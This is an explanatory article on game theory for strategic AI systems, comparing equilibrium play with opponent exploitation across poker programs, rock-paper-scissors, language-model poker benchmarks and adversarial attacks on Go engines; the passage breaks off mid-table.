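# Opponent exploitation and equilibrium play in strategic AI systems

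## Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

Opponent exploitation and equilibrium play are two approaches to choosing actions when the outcome also depends on what other parties choose. A program that plays an equilibrium uses a strategy that no opponent can take advantage of. A program that exploits its opponent estimates how that opponent behaves and chooses the actions that earn the most if the estimate is right. Both approaches come from game theory, the mathematical study of interaction between self-interested parties. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) uses "game" in this technical sense, which includes auctions, negotiation and security as well as cards. Most of the experiments, however, use card games or even simpler games.

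### Strategies and best responses

In rock-paper-scissors, two players simultaneously show one of three moves. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The winner scores 1, the loser scores −1, and a tie gives both 0. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) uses this game in its experiments because the simple rules let players concentrate on modelling each other.

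A strategy specifies what a player does in every situation the game can produce. In rock-paper-scissors, "always play paper" is a strategy. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the moves and picks one at random each round. Uniform play, for example, chooses each move a third of the time. The payoff of a mixed strategy is an average over many rounds.

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. This lean towards rock is exaggerated but has some basis, since about 35% of people open with rock according to *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, a forum post by a hobbyist who wrote programs for the game. Against this opponent, paper wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, so it averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Rock wins as often as it loses and averages 0. Scissors loses half the rounds and wins a quarter,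 so it averages −0.25.

Paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the others. If u(s, t) is the average payoff of strategy s against strategy t, a best response to t is any s that maximises u(s, t). Mixing in rock or scissors would only lower the average, so a player who is certain of the opponent's strategy has no reason to randomise.

Always playing paper against a rock-heavy player may stop working, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win 1 every round until the player changes. In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul had participants play 300 rounds against another person and found strong evidence that they exploited their opponents' patterns. Uniform play can't be exploited this way, because on average it wins, ties and loses equally often whatever the opponent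 does. It therefore earns an average of 0 against every opponent, including the rock-heavy player.

### Equilibrium and the value of a game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) built on the existing theory of two-person games to define an equilibrium for games in general. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with equal probability. Neither can gain by switching, because every move earns 0 on average against an opponent who plays this way. If one player always plays paper and the other favors rock, they are not in equilibrium, because the second player would gain by switching to scissors.

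Rock-paper-scissors is also a zero-sum game, meaning one side's gain is always the other side's loss. In a general-sum game, the players' interests may partly overlap. For example, two firms negotiating a contract want different prices, but both may lose if the talks collapse.

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, on which the theory of two-player zero-sum games rests. If a player must announce a mixed strategy before the opponent replies, the best average payoff the player can guarantee is max over s of min over t of u(s, t). If the opponent must announce first, the lowest average to which the opponent can hold the player is min over t of max over s of u(s, t). These numbers can differ when players may use only single moves. In rock-paper-scissors they would be -1 and 1, because whoever announces a move loses to the reply. Von Neumann proved that they are equal when mixed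 strategies are allowed. This common number is the game value, v, which is the highest average the player can secure against any opponent. It is 0 for rock-paper-scissors, but a game that favours one seat has a positive value for that seat and a negative value for the other.

An equilibrium strategy in such a game guarantees a player at least v. If there are several equilibria, they all give the same payoffs. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling note in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* that pairing a strategy from one equilibrium with a strategy from another also gives an equilibrium, so a player does not need to guess which one the opponent has chosen. In games with more than two players, or with partly shared interests, an equilibrium strategy carries no such guarantee.

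### Exploitability and exploitation gain

Two measures describe what a strategy risks and what it wins. Exploitability is how far below the game value an opponent who knows the strategy can push it:

exploitability of s = v − min over t of u(s, t)

Exploitation gain is what the strategy earns above the game value against a particular flawed opponent:

exploitation gain of s against t = u(s, t) − v

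Always playing paper has an exploitability of 0 − (−1) = 1 and an exploitation gain of 0.25 against the rock-heavy opponent. This gain equals the opponent's own exploitability, which is the most anyone can gain from a player in a two-player zero-sum game. Other strategies fall between always playing paper and equilibrium play, such as playing paper two thirds of the time, rock one third and scissors never.

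| Strategy | Gain per round against the rock-heavy opponent | Exploitability per round |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 0 | 0 |
| Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The intermediate strategy keeps two thirds of the gain for one third of the exposure.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) defines the gain slightly differently, subtracting what an equilibrium strategy actually earns against the same opponent instead of the game value used in the formula above. The two definitions agree in rock-paper-scissors, where uniform play always earns exactly 0, but they can differ in richer games. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) explains why by distinguishing two kinds of mistake: taking an action that loses value even to an equilibrium opponent, and taking only sound actions but with the wrong frequencies, which loses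 nothing until an opponent adjusts. Rock-paper-scissors allows only frequency mistakes, but poker allows both kinds, so a bad enough poker player loses money to an equilibrium strategy even though it doesn't try to exploit anyone.

### Hidden information and poker

In a game of imperfect information, something is hidden from a player, such as an opponent's cards. Chess is not such a game, because both players see everything that has happened. The situations that a player cannot tell apart form an information set. For example, a player who holds a queen and cannot see whether the opponent holds a jack or a king must choose each action with the same probability in both cases.

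Hidden information also makes randomising valuable. A chess program can play optimally without randomising because it has nothing to conceal, but a poker player who bets only with strong cards lets an attentive opponent fold to every bet. Von Neumann thought games like poker were closer to ordinary affairs than chess is. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a poker program, opens with his remark that "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception".

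Full poker was far too large for early theorists to analyze, so they invented small versions. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) uses a deck of three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player puts one unit in the pot and draws a card, then they take turns to bet one more unit or pass. A player who passes when facing a bet gives up the pot, and otherwise the higher card wins. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, which includes bluffing with the lowest card one time in three after the first player passes.

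The second player always bets with a 3 and must bluff with a 1 exactly a third of the time. Suppose the first player has passed with a 2 and now faces a bet. The second player holds a 3 three times in four, so calling wins 2 a quarter of the time and loses 2 the rest, for an average loss of 1, the same as folding. If the second player bluffed more often, the first would profit by always calling with a 2, and if less often, by always folding. Kuhn calculated that the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand when both play optimally, and suggested that the disadvantage comes from having to act first.

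Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012), in *Bayes' Bluff*, designed Leduc hold'em, a larger game than Kuhn's, to keep the strategic elements of the casino game at a size that a computer can handle fully. It has six cards (two suits of three), one private card each, one shared card face up on the table, and two rounds of betting. Bowling and colleagues count 12 information sets in Kuhn's game and 288 in Leduc. Caen and colleagues count 936 in Leduc because they treat cards of the same rank but different suits as distinct, although the suit never affects who wins. On either count, the game is small enough to compute exact best responses. Caen and colleagues could therefore calculate that one of their test opponents, which raised far too often, was exploitable for 1.26 big blinds a hand (the big blind is a forced opening bet). Their program won 0.839 big blinds a hand against this opponent,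 compared with 0.018 for an equilibrium strategy.

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages between four rounds of betting. At each turn a player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise (increase the bet). Limit hold'em fixes the size of raises, while no-limit hold'em lets players bet up to all their chips. Bowling and colleagues count about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points in heads-up (two-player) limit hold'em. Moravčík and colleagues put the number for heads-up no-limit above 10¹⁶⁰, comparable to Go.

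Researchers settled on two-player poker because it rules out collusion between opponents and produces a clear winner, according to *OpenHoldem* (2020). The minimax theorem also applies to this form of the game. Research programs competed in the Annual Computer Poker Competition from 2006 to 2018, and researchers still use poker as a test. In March 2026, Provost and colleagues opened a public benchmark in which general-purpose language models play heads-up no-limit hold'em against a near-equilibrium program.

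### Units, and what a match result hides

Before each hand, one player posts a small blind and the other a big blind twice as large. Researchers state winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, abbreviated mbb/h or mbb/g ("per game"). Johanson and colleagues use millibets, thousandths of the smaller fixed bet in limit hold'em, which equals the big blind. Poker players prefer big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), and 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/h. Provost and colleagues report that their program beat Slumbot, the last champion of the annual competition, by 19.4 bb/100, which *PokerSkill* (2026) gives as 194 mbb per hand.

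A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h, the average of a big blind and a small one. Professionals regard 50 mbb/h as a sizable margin. Bowling and colleagues treat limit hold'em as "essentially solved" by any strategy with an exploitability under 1 mbb/h. They imagine someone playing a perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Even after those roughly 61 million hands, the luck of the cards would leave an edge of 1 mbb/h statistically indistinguishable from zero.

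Luck also makes the results of ordinary matches hard to interpret. Johanson and colleagues estimate that a player who is 10 mb/h stronger needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead. But even a match long enough to remove luck does not measure exploitability. Moravčík and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a uniform player ties on average with one who almost always shows rock. In no-limit poker, they found that Slumbot and Act1, another competition program, finished within 20 mbb/g of each other head to head, yet Act1 was 1,300 mbb/g less exploitable in a search for weaknesses. The search gives only a lower bound on each program's exploitability, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

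### The sure floor or the larger gain

In a two-player zero-sum game, the designers of an equilibrium player know its minimum expected payoff before it plays anyone. McCracken and Bowling note that it also avoids the early period of weak play that comes with gathering data on an opponent. But in an international rock-paper-scissors contest for programs that they describe, the equilibrium player, which chose at random, came 20th of 25 because it only broke even with the weak programs that its rivals were beating. Southey and colleagues call equilibrium play a "pessimistic viewpoint" for a similar reason, since it prepares for a perfect opponent while real ones, human or machine, have weaknesses that can be exploited for money.

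The choice between exploitation and equilibrium play depends largely on how far a system can trust its opponent model, its estimate of how a particular opponent acts in each situation. Always playing paper earns 0.25 while the opponent keeps favouring rock but loses 1 if the opponent has switched to scissors, so it beats uniform play only if the chance of a switch is below one in five. Playing two thirds paper and one third rock earns less but beats uniform play until that chance reaches one in three. Those who favour equilibrium play would accept uniform play's guaranteed average of zero because a system seldom knows the chance of a switch, while those who favour exploitation would rely on the model for the larger gain. McCracken and Bowling combine the two approaches by capping the possible loss and then looking for the strategy that earns most under the cap.

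## The case for equilibrium play

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy needs no data on the opponent, so it is as strong in the first hand as in the thousandth. A player who models opponents is vulnerable to someone who folds for an hour to look weak and then stops, but an equilibrium player can't be baited this way because their choices don't depend on what the opponent did in earlier hands. Those who favour equilibrium play add that it still profits from many of the opponent's mistakes without having to identify them.

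Kuhn's three-card game shows which mistakes these are. Suppose the second player follows the equilibrium strategy, and the first player passes with a 1 and then faces a bet. The second player never bets a 2 here, so they must hold the 3, and the first player loses 2 units by calling but only 1 by folding. A first player who always passes and then calls with a 1 loses an extra unit in one hand out of six. That averages 1/6 of a unit per hand, three times the 1/18 that the first player loses anyway when both play the equilibrium, and the second player gains it without having to notice the habit. A first player who calls too often with a 2, however, loses nothing extra, because the equilibrium rate of bluffing makes calling and folding equally good.

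### Learning from regret

Most strong poker programs find their strategies through counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program plays against itself many times and shifts towards the actions it should have taken. It builds on regret matching, a rule that Hart and Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, according to Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. The regret for an action is the amount by which it would have out-earned what the player actually did. After every round, the player adds the new regrets to a running total R(a) for each action a, and then chooses the next action with probability

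p(a) = max(R(a), 0) / Σ_b max(R(b), 0)

If no total is positive, the player chooses every action with equal probability.

Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors plays rock and loses to paper. Paper would have tied and scissors would have won, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, the player plays paper with probability 1/3, scissors with probability 2/3 and never rock. Suppose the player plays scissors and loses to rock. This adds 1 to the total for rock and 2 to the total for paper. The totals for rock, paper and scissors are now 1, 3 and 2, so the next probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

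These probabilities can keep swinging, but if both players of a zero-sum game use regret matching, their average strategies converge to an equilibrium, as Nebel and Mattmüller state in *Game Theory*. To see why, suppose that neither player could have earned more than ε extra per round by sticking to one strategy throughout. A best response to the other side's average strategy then earns at most ε more per round than the player actually earned. One side's earnings are the other's losses, so the actual earnings sum to zero, and the exploitabilities of the two average strategies add up to at most 2ε. Under regret matching, total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so ε shrinks towards zero.

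Applying this rule to complete poker strategies is impractical, since even Leduc hold'em has over 10⁸⁶ of them before counting randomised ones. CFR instead keeps a running total for each action at each information set. It compares counterfactual values, which it calculates as if the player had tried to reach the information set, weighting each hidden possibility by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to it.

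In Kuhn's game, for instance, CFR can start with both players choosing at random. Suppose the first player has passed with a 2 and now faces a bet. The opponent is equally likely to hold a 1 or a 3, so calling averages 0, folding loses 1, and the current half-and-half mixture averages −0.5. The regret is therefore +0.5 for calling and −0.5 for folding. The program multiplies both by 1/6, the chance that the first player gets a 2 (1/3) times the chance that the opponent bets (1/2). This adds 1/12 to the total for calling and subtracts 1/12 from the total for folding, so in the next iteration the player always calls in this situation. Frequent calls make bluffs lose more often, which lowers the opponent's running total for bluffing, and over many iterations the opponent's average approaches the equilibrium rate of one bluff in three.

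Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant called CFR+, which resets every negative total to zero. Folding would then restart from 0 instead of −1/12, so the player could return to it as soon as it became useful.

### The solution of limit hold'em

In January 2015, Bowling and colleagues announced that they had used CFR+ to solve heads-up limit hold'em so closely that a lifetime of play could not distinguish their strategy from an exact solution. After they merged equivalent situations, the game still had 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets. A cluster of 200 computers ran for 68.5 days and completed 1,579 iterations. The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g. The team also calculated that the dealer's seat is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g.

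Cepheus has no model of its opponents. Over two years, visitors to its website played 3,564,094 hands against it and lost an average of 170 mbb/g. This was not a match against professionals, and most visitors left before finishing 100 hands. Bowling and colleagues therefore separately analyzed players with at least 500 hands, ranking them by their results on half of their hands. On the other half, the top fifth still lost 87 mbb/g.

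An earlier program from the same university, Polaris, narrowly lost to professionals at limit hold'em in 2007 and narrowly beat them in 2008. The 2008 version made a small adjustment for human weaknesses, based on a general belief about people rather than an estimate of how any one of them played. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues explain in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that some of its five strategies came from altered games, such as one that paid the winner 7% extra. The designers wanted more aggressive play, which poker experts recommend against weak opponents.

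### Refining a strategy during play

No-limit hold'em was too large to solve in this way. Programs instead solved an abstraction, a smaller game that groups similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes. During play, they matched each real situation to a similar one in the smaller game. One such program, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/g in 2015.

Subgame solving improves on this kind of rough strategy, or blueprint, by working out the rest of the hand in more detail once play reaches a particular point. In chess this is straightforward, because the best move depends only on the position. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) uses a coin game to show why hidden information complicates subgame solving. Player 1 sees how a coin has landed and then either sells it or plays on. Selling earns $0.50 if the coin landed heads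 and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side, winning $1 from player 1 if right and losing $1 to player 1 if wrong.

Player 2 does best by guessing heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Player 1 then gains an average of $0.50 by playing on with heads and loses an average of $0.50 with tails, the same as by selling, so player 1 averages zero either way. If selling earned $0.50 with tails and lost $0.50 with heads, player 2 would have to reverse the percentages. The guessing stage would be the same in both games, so player 2 can't find the right strategy for it by studying that stage alone.

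Suppose the blueprint has player 1 play on three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. When player 1 plays on, the coin is then heads 60% of the time. The simplest kind of subgame solving assumes this percentage is fixed, so player 2 always guesses heads. Player 1 can respond by selling whenever the coin lands heads and playing on whenever it lands tails, which earns an average of $0.75. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe. Like exploitation based on a wrong opponent model, it fails because it relies on an estimate of how player 1 behaves.

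Safe subgame solving works even if the estimate is wrong. The program first calculates how much player 1 could earn with each side of the coin by playing on against player 2's blueprint. The blueprint guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits, so playing on is worth $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. The program then solves a modified subgame in which player 1 can either accept that amount or continue. Always guessing heads would now be a mistake, because player 1 would continue with tails and earn $1 instead of $0.50. Since player 2 can always fall back on the blueprint, the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

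Brown and Sandholm improve on this with reach subgame solving, which also accounts for what player 1 gave up to reach the subgame. If player 1 plays on with heads, they have turned down $0.50. Player 2 can therefore let player 1 earn up to $0.50 with heads in the guessing stage, which allows player 2 to guess tails more often.

### DeepStack and Libratus

DeepStack, Moravčík and colleagues' poker program, re-solves the game at every decision and never stores a complete strategy. It carries forward only the probability of each hand it could hold, given its own actions so far, and a limit on what the opponent could earn with each possible hand. The opponent's bets change neither of these. A neural network trained on millions of randomly generated poker situations estimates the values further ahead in the game, so each decision takes a few seconds on one graphics card.

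In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands of heads-up no-limit poker against DeepStack. It won 492 mbb/g, almost ten times what professionals consider a sizable margin. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 hands the researchers requested. After an adjustment for luck, DeepStack was ahead of all 11, but its lead of 70 mbb/g over the best of them could have been chance. DeepStack learned nothing from human games. To speed up some calculations, it used an estimate of the opponent's likely hands, but it derived this estimate from its own previous solution, not from the opponent's habits.

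Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus beat four professional specialists in a no-limit poker competition from 11 to 30 January 2017. It followed an abstraction-based strategy early in each hand and used subgame solving nearer the end. If an opponent bets an amount that is not in the abstraction, subgame solving can also compute a response to that exact bet, whereas older programs treated it as a similar bet in the abstraction. None of these calculations requires a model of the human player. Libratus's successor, Pluribus, played six-player poker, where the two-player guarantee does not hold.

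### Language models against equilibrium solvers

In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play 100 games against each of several older poker programs, switching seats halfway. CFR+ beat all eight at Leduc hold'em. CFR+ would have needed too much computation for limit hold'em, so the researchers used a neural-network version, DeepCFR, which also beat all eight. The table shows how many chips each model lost and includes DMC, a program that learned by playing itself but does not compute an equilibrium.

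| Language model | Lost to CFR+ (Leduc) | Lost to DMC (Leduc) | Lost to DeepCFR (limit hold'em) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 114 | 124 | 323.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 73 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25 | 18 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54 | 75 | 73.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 71 | 90 | 206.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 24 | 22 | 205 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 43 | 167 |
| o4-mini | 8 | 33.5 | 117 |

This is weaker support for equilibrium play than it may seem. A player can lose up to 14 chips in a single game of Leduc, so the 8 chips that GPT-4o and o4-mini lost to CFR+ over 100 games may have been bad luck. DMC also beat every model at both games, and at Leduc it won more from six of the eight models than CFR+ did. The models made basic errors that many competent opponents could punish. GPT-4o described a king and a ten as a weak hand, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning, and Qwen2.5-3B wrote that it should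 fold and then raised. Dai and colleagues improved play by training a language model to query a solver for the right action.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to newer ones. Researchers can test newer models on the public benchmark by Provost and colleagues.

### How exploitable the approximations are

The guarantee that makes equilibrium play attractive holds only for an exact equilibrium. Cepheus comes close enough for the difference not to matter, which its designers could check by calculating its exploitability. For DeepStack, Moravčík and colleagues instead proved that if the neural network's errors are below ε and the program runs T iterations at each decision, its exploitability is below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But to play at human speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and they acknowledge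 that the proof then no longer applies.

For years nobody could measure how far programs for limit hold'em poker were from equilibrium, because finding a best response by checking every game state would have taken ten years, even at three billion states a second. In 2011 Johanson and colleagues cut the time to about a day on 72 processors, mainly by reusing calculations for hands that the opponent cannot tell apart. They then tested programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant, had beaten Hyperborean by 3 mbb/g and PULPO by 9. PULPO's exploitability was 399 mbb/g, but Rockhopper's was 300, more than twice Hyperborean's 135.

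Solving an abstraction more exactly did not always help either. After enough iterations, the strategies that Johanson and colleagues tested kept improving in the abstract game but slowly became more exploitable in the full game. Match results can fail to reveal this problem. Bowling and colleagues found that the 2009 version of Hyperborean did no worse against Cepheus than the 2008 version, although its exploitability had risen from 267 to 441 mbb/g. Cepheus won only 19 mbb/g from the 2009 version because an equilibrium strategy does not adjust to exploit such weaknesses.

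In no-limit hold'em the flaws were much larger. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, searched for them with local best response. This method uses a program's action probabilities to work out which hands it is likely to hold, then makes the bet that would earn most if both sides only checked or called from then on. Because this is a legal way to play, its winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The top three programs of the 2016 competition had finished within 24 mbb/h of each other. Lisý and Bowling tested two of these and two older programs, and found that each was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/h, about four times what a player would lose by folding every hand.

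Most of this came from grouping different hands together, but restricting the bet sizes could also lead to large losses. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguished every hand but whose model of the game included only one bet size besides going all-in. Its exploitability was 90 mbb/h against opponents limited to the same bets, but local best response won 2,403 mbb/h against it when allowed to use other bet sizes.

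Local best response found no weakness in DeepStack and lost at least 350 mbb/g to it. DeepStack evidently lacks the glaring flaws of the older programs, but it may have subtler ones that the technique missed. When Lisý and Bowling limited local best response to the bets included in their test program, it lost 536 mbb/h, even though a true best response would have won 90 mbb/h.

Defenders of approximate equilibrium play can reply that these tests give the attacker far more information than a real opponent has, and that a flaw does little harm if no opponent can find it. Johanson and colleagues themselves thought it unlikely that anyone could win the full 135 mbb/g from Hyperborean without knowing its complete strategy in advance.

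### Adversarial policies in Go

Experiments with Go programs show that attackers can find serious flaws without access to a program's inner workings. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing itself and is far stronger than any human. It might seem hard to exploit, because Go has no hidden information and idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo. They could see the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but not its weights. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, which made it an exploiter with an excellent opponent model.

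The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often just one move before. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one step of its search), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

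Yet this adversary loses to amateurs, because it plays Go badly and wins only by exploiting a flaw in KataGo's play. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from its games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Other people have since used the method against several other leading programs, so exploiting the flaw did not require access to the particular program under attack.

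KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it began winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One repeated the cycle of attack and defence nine times, and the other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's. New or retrained adversaries beat every defence in a large share of games.

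| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 | Wang and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |
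| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences had some effect. After nine rounds, the defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, and one newly trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. But protection against known attacks did not extend to slight variations. The new rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, changes that matter little to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that did not use rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

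None of these Go programs computes an equilibrium with CFR. Both research teams suggest that CFR, or training against a varied population of opponents, might produce players that are harder to exploit, but neither tested this. Their results show that a superhuman player can be highly exploitable, but not that a close approximation to equilibrium would be.

### Why winning does not show that a system is unexploitable

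A match tests a strategy against one opponent, but exploitability depends on the most damaging opponent possible, which may play in ways no sensible player would. Ordinary opponents, whether people or similar programs, mostly lead a game into familiar situations. Self-play has the same limitation, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that neither side would choose. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this caused KataGo's blind spot.

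Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, gives a recent example from Legends of Code and Magic, a card game for AI competitions. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses its moves without looking ahead. Rubin built a program that does look ahead, using a method with no equilibrium guarantee, and one version won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL. Rubin then trained a separate attacker against each program. ByteRL's attacker won 90% of its games, while the other won only 62%. The comparison is rough, because Rubin trained one attacker per program and let the new program know its opponent's deck when it played the attacker but not when it played ByteRL. Still, a 28-point gap is large for two programs that were almost even against each other.

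Failed attacks are also limited evidence, since a stronger attacker may succeed. Calculating a program's maximum loss exactly accounts for every possible opponent, as it did for Cepheus, but no-limit hold'em and Go are far too large for this calculation. In such games, designers can report which attacks a program has survived, but they cannot give its maximum loss.

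## The case for modelling the opponent and exploiting its errors

Real opponents make mistakes, and an equilibrium strategy captures only part of the profit available from them. Cepheus won only about 4% of what a perfect counter-strategy would have won from the 2009 version of Hyperborean. Those who favour exploitation regard the other 96% as lost profit. They can also argue that in games as large as no-limit hold'em, the designers of equilibrium programs cannot state a maximum loss anyway, so a program that ignores its opponent gives up profit in exchange for only a partial guarantee.

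*Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) gives a simple example. Against a poker player who always folds, the best strategy is to raise every time. An equilibrium strategy would still fold some weak hands, no matter how often the opponent had folded before.

To exploit an opponent, a program needs a model of that opponent and a response to the model. The response is the easier part, because computing a best response takes a single pass through the game. Ganzfried and Sandholm could compute one in minutes or even seconds for a coarse abstraction of limit hold'em, while finding an equilibrium for a large abstraction typically took several weeks. Building an accurate model from the few hands a program sees is harder.

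### Counting actions

In rock-paper-scissors, a program can model its opponent with just three running counts. It starts with a few imaginary observations of each move, adds one to a move's count whenever the opponent plays it, and divides each count by the total to estimate the probability of that move. The imaginary observations are a prior, a starting belief that the real data gradually outweigh.

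Suppose the program starts with a count of two for each move and then plays 20 rounds against the rock-heavy player from earlier, who plays rock 10 times and paper and scissors 5 times each. It then estimates the probability of rock at 12/26 (46%) and of paper and scissors at 7/26 each (27%). Paper is the best response, with an estimated payoff of 0.19 a round, which approaches the true payoff of 0.25 as the rounds go on. Ganzfried notes in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) that the same method works in any game without hidden information, with a separate set of counts for each decision.

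Opponents are harder to model in poker, because a program that folds knows that its opponent bet but never sees the opponent's cards. Johanson and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 2007 by working from complete records of an opponent's play. Their method, frequentist best response, counts how often the opponent folds, calls and raises in each information set of an abstraction, and then computes a best response to those frequencies. Where the records contain no example, it assumes that the opponent calls. They usually collected 5 million hands of the opponent playing against a simple program that called or raised at random, because random play produced a wider range of situations than strong play did. A person playing 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day would need almost six years to play that many.

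Ganzfried and Sandholm wanted a program that could learn during a match, without seeing folded cards. Theirs begins by assuming that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy and adjusts this assumption as evidence arrives. If the equilibrium takes action a with probability p*(a), and the opponent has taken it c(a) times in n observations, the estimate is

(N × p*(a) + c(a)) / (N + n)

where N is the number of imaginary hands that stand for the starting assumption. Suppose the equilibrium raises half the time when first to act, N is 10, and the opponent has raised in 6 hands out of 20. The estimate is 11/30, or 37%. After 60 raises in 200 hands it is 31%, close to the observed rate of 30%.

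The program must still guess which hands the opponent has stopped raising. It assumes they are the weakest hands in the equilibrium's raising range, so it models an opponent who raises 30% of the time as raising with the best 30% of hands. This assumption is deliberately cautious because it treats the opponent's play as sensible wherever the observed counts allow. In limit hold'em, the program won significantly more than an approximate equilibrium strategy did against several opponents, including entrants from recent competitions. But the guess can be wrong. An opponent who sets traps by calling with very strong hands may raise just as rarely, and the best response to that opponent is different.

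### Updating beliefs about hidden cards

A Bayesian program instead assigns a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using. After every hand, it raises the probabilities of the strategies that made the observed actions likely and lowers the others.

Kuhn's three-card game gives a small example. Suppose the first player believes that the opponent is equally likely to be honest or a bluffer. Both kinds always bet with a 3, but after a pass the honest kind never bets with a 1 and the bluffer always does. The first player passes with a 2 and faces a bet. Before the bet, the opponent was equally likely to hold a 1 or a 3, so an honest opponent would have bet half the time and a bluffer every time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a bluffer is now

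(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

A bluffer who bets here holds a 1 half the time, so the overall chance that the opponent has a 1 is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Calling therefore wins 2 units a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average loss of 2/3. Folding loses 1, so the player should call.

Calling also reveals the opponent's card. If it is a 1, the opponent must be a bluffer. If it is a 3, the odds go back to even, because both kinds of opponent always bet with a 3. A player who folds learns only that the opponent bet, so an exploiter may sometimes want to call at a small loss to improve its model of the opponent.

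### Models that never reach the true strategy

Real poker has far too many possible strategies to list, so in *Bayes' Bluff* Southey and colleagues drew a small number at random before the match and updated the probabilities of only those. Ganzfried regards this as the most effective earlier approach but proves that such sampling methods are not consistent. Even if the opponent never changes strategy, the model may not approach that strategy as the number of hands grows.

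One of Ganzfried's proofs uses an opponent who plays rock 80% of the time. If none of the sampled strategies plays rock more than half the time, no weighting of them can reach 80%, so the model underestimates how often the opponent plays rock. This error may do no harm, because paper can still be the best response to the model.

Another example is more troubling. The opponent plays uniformly, and the program has sampled three strategies whose average is exactly uniform:

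| Sampled strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Probability of one rock, one paper and one scissors, in that order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.030 |

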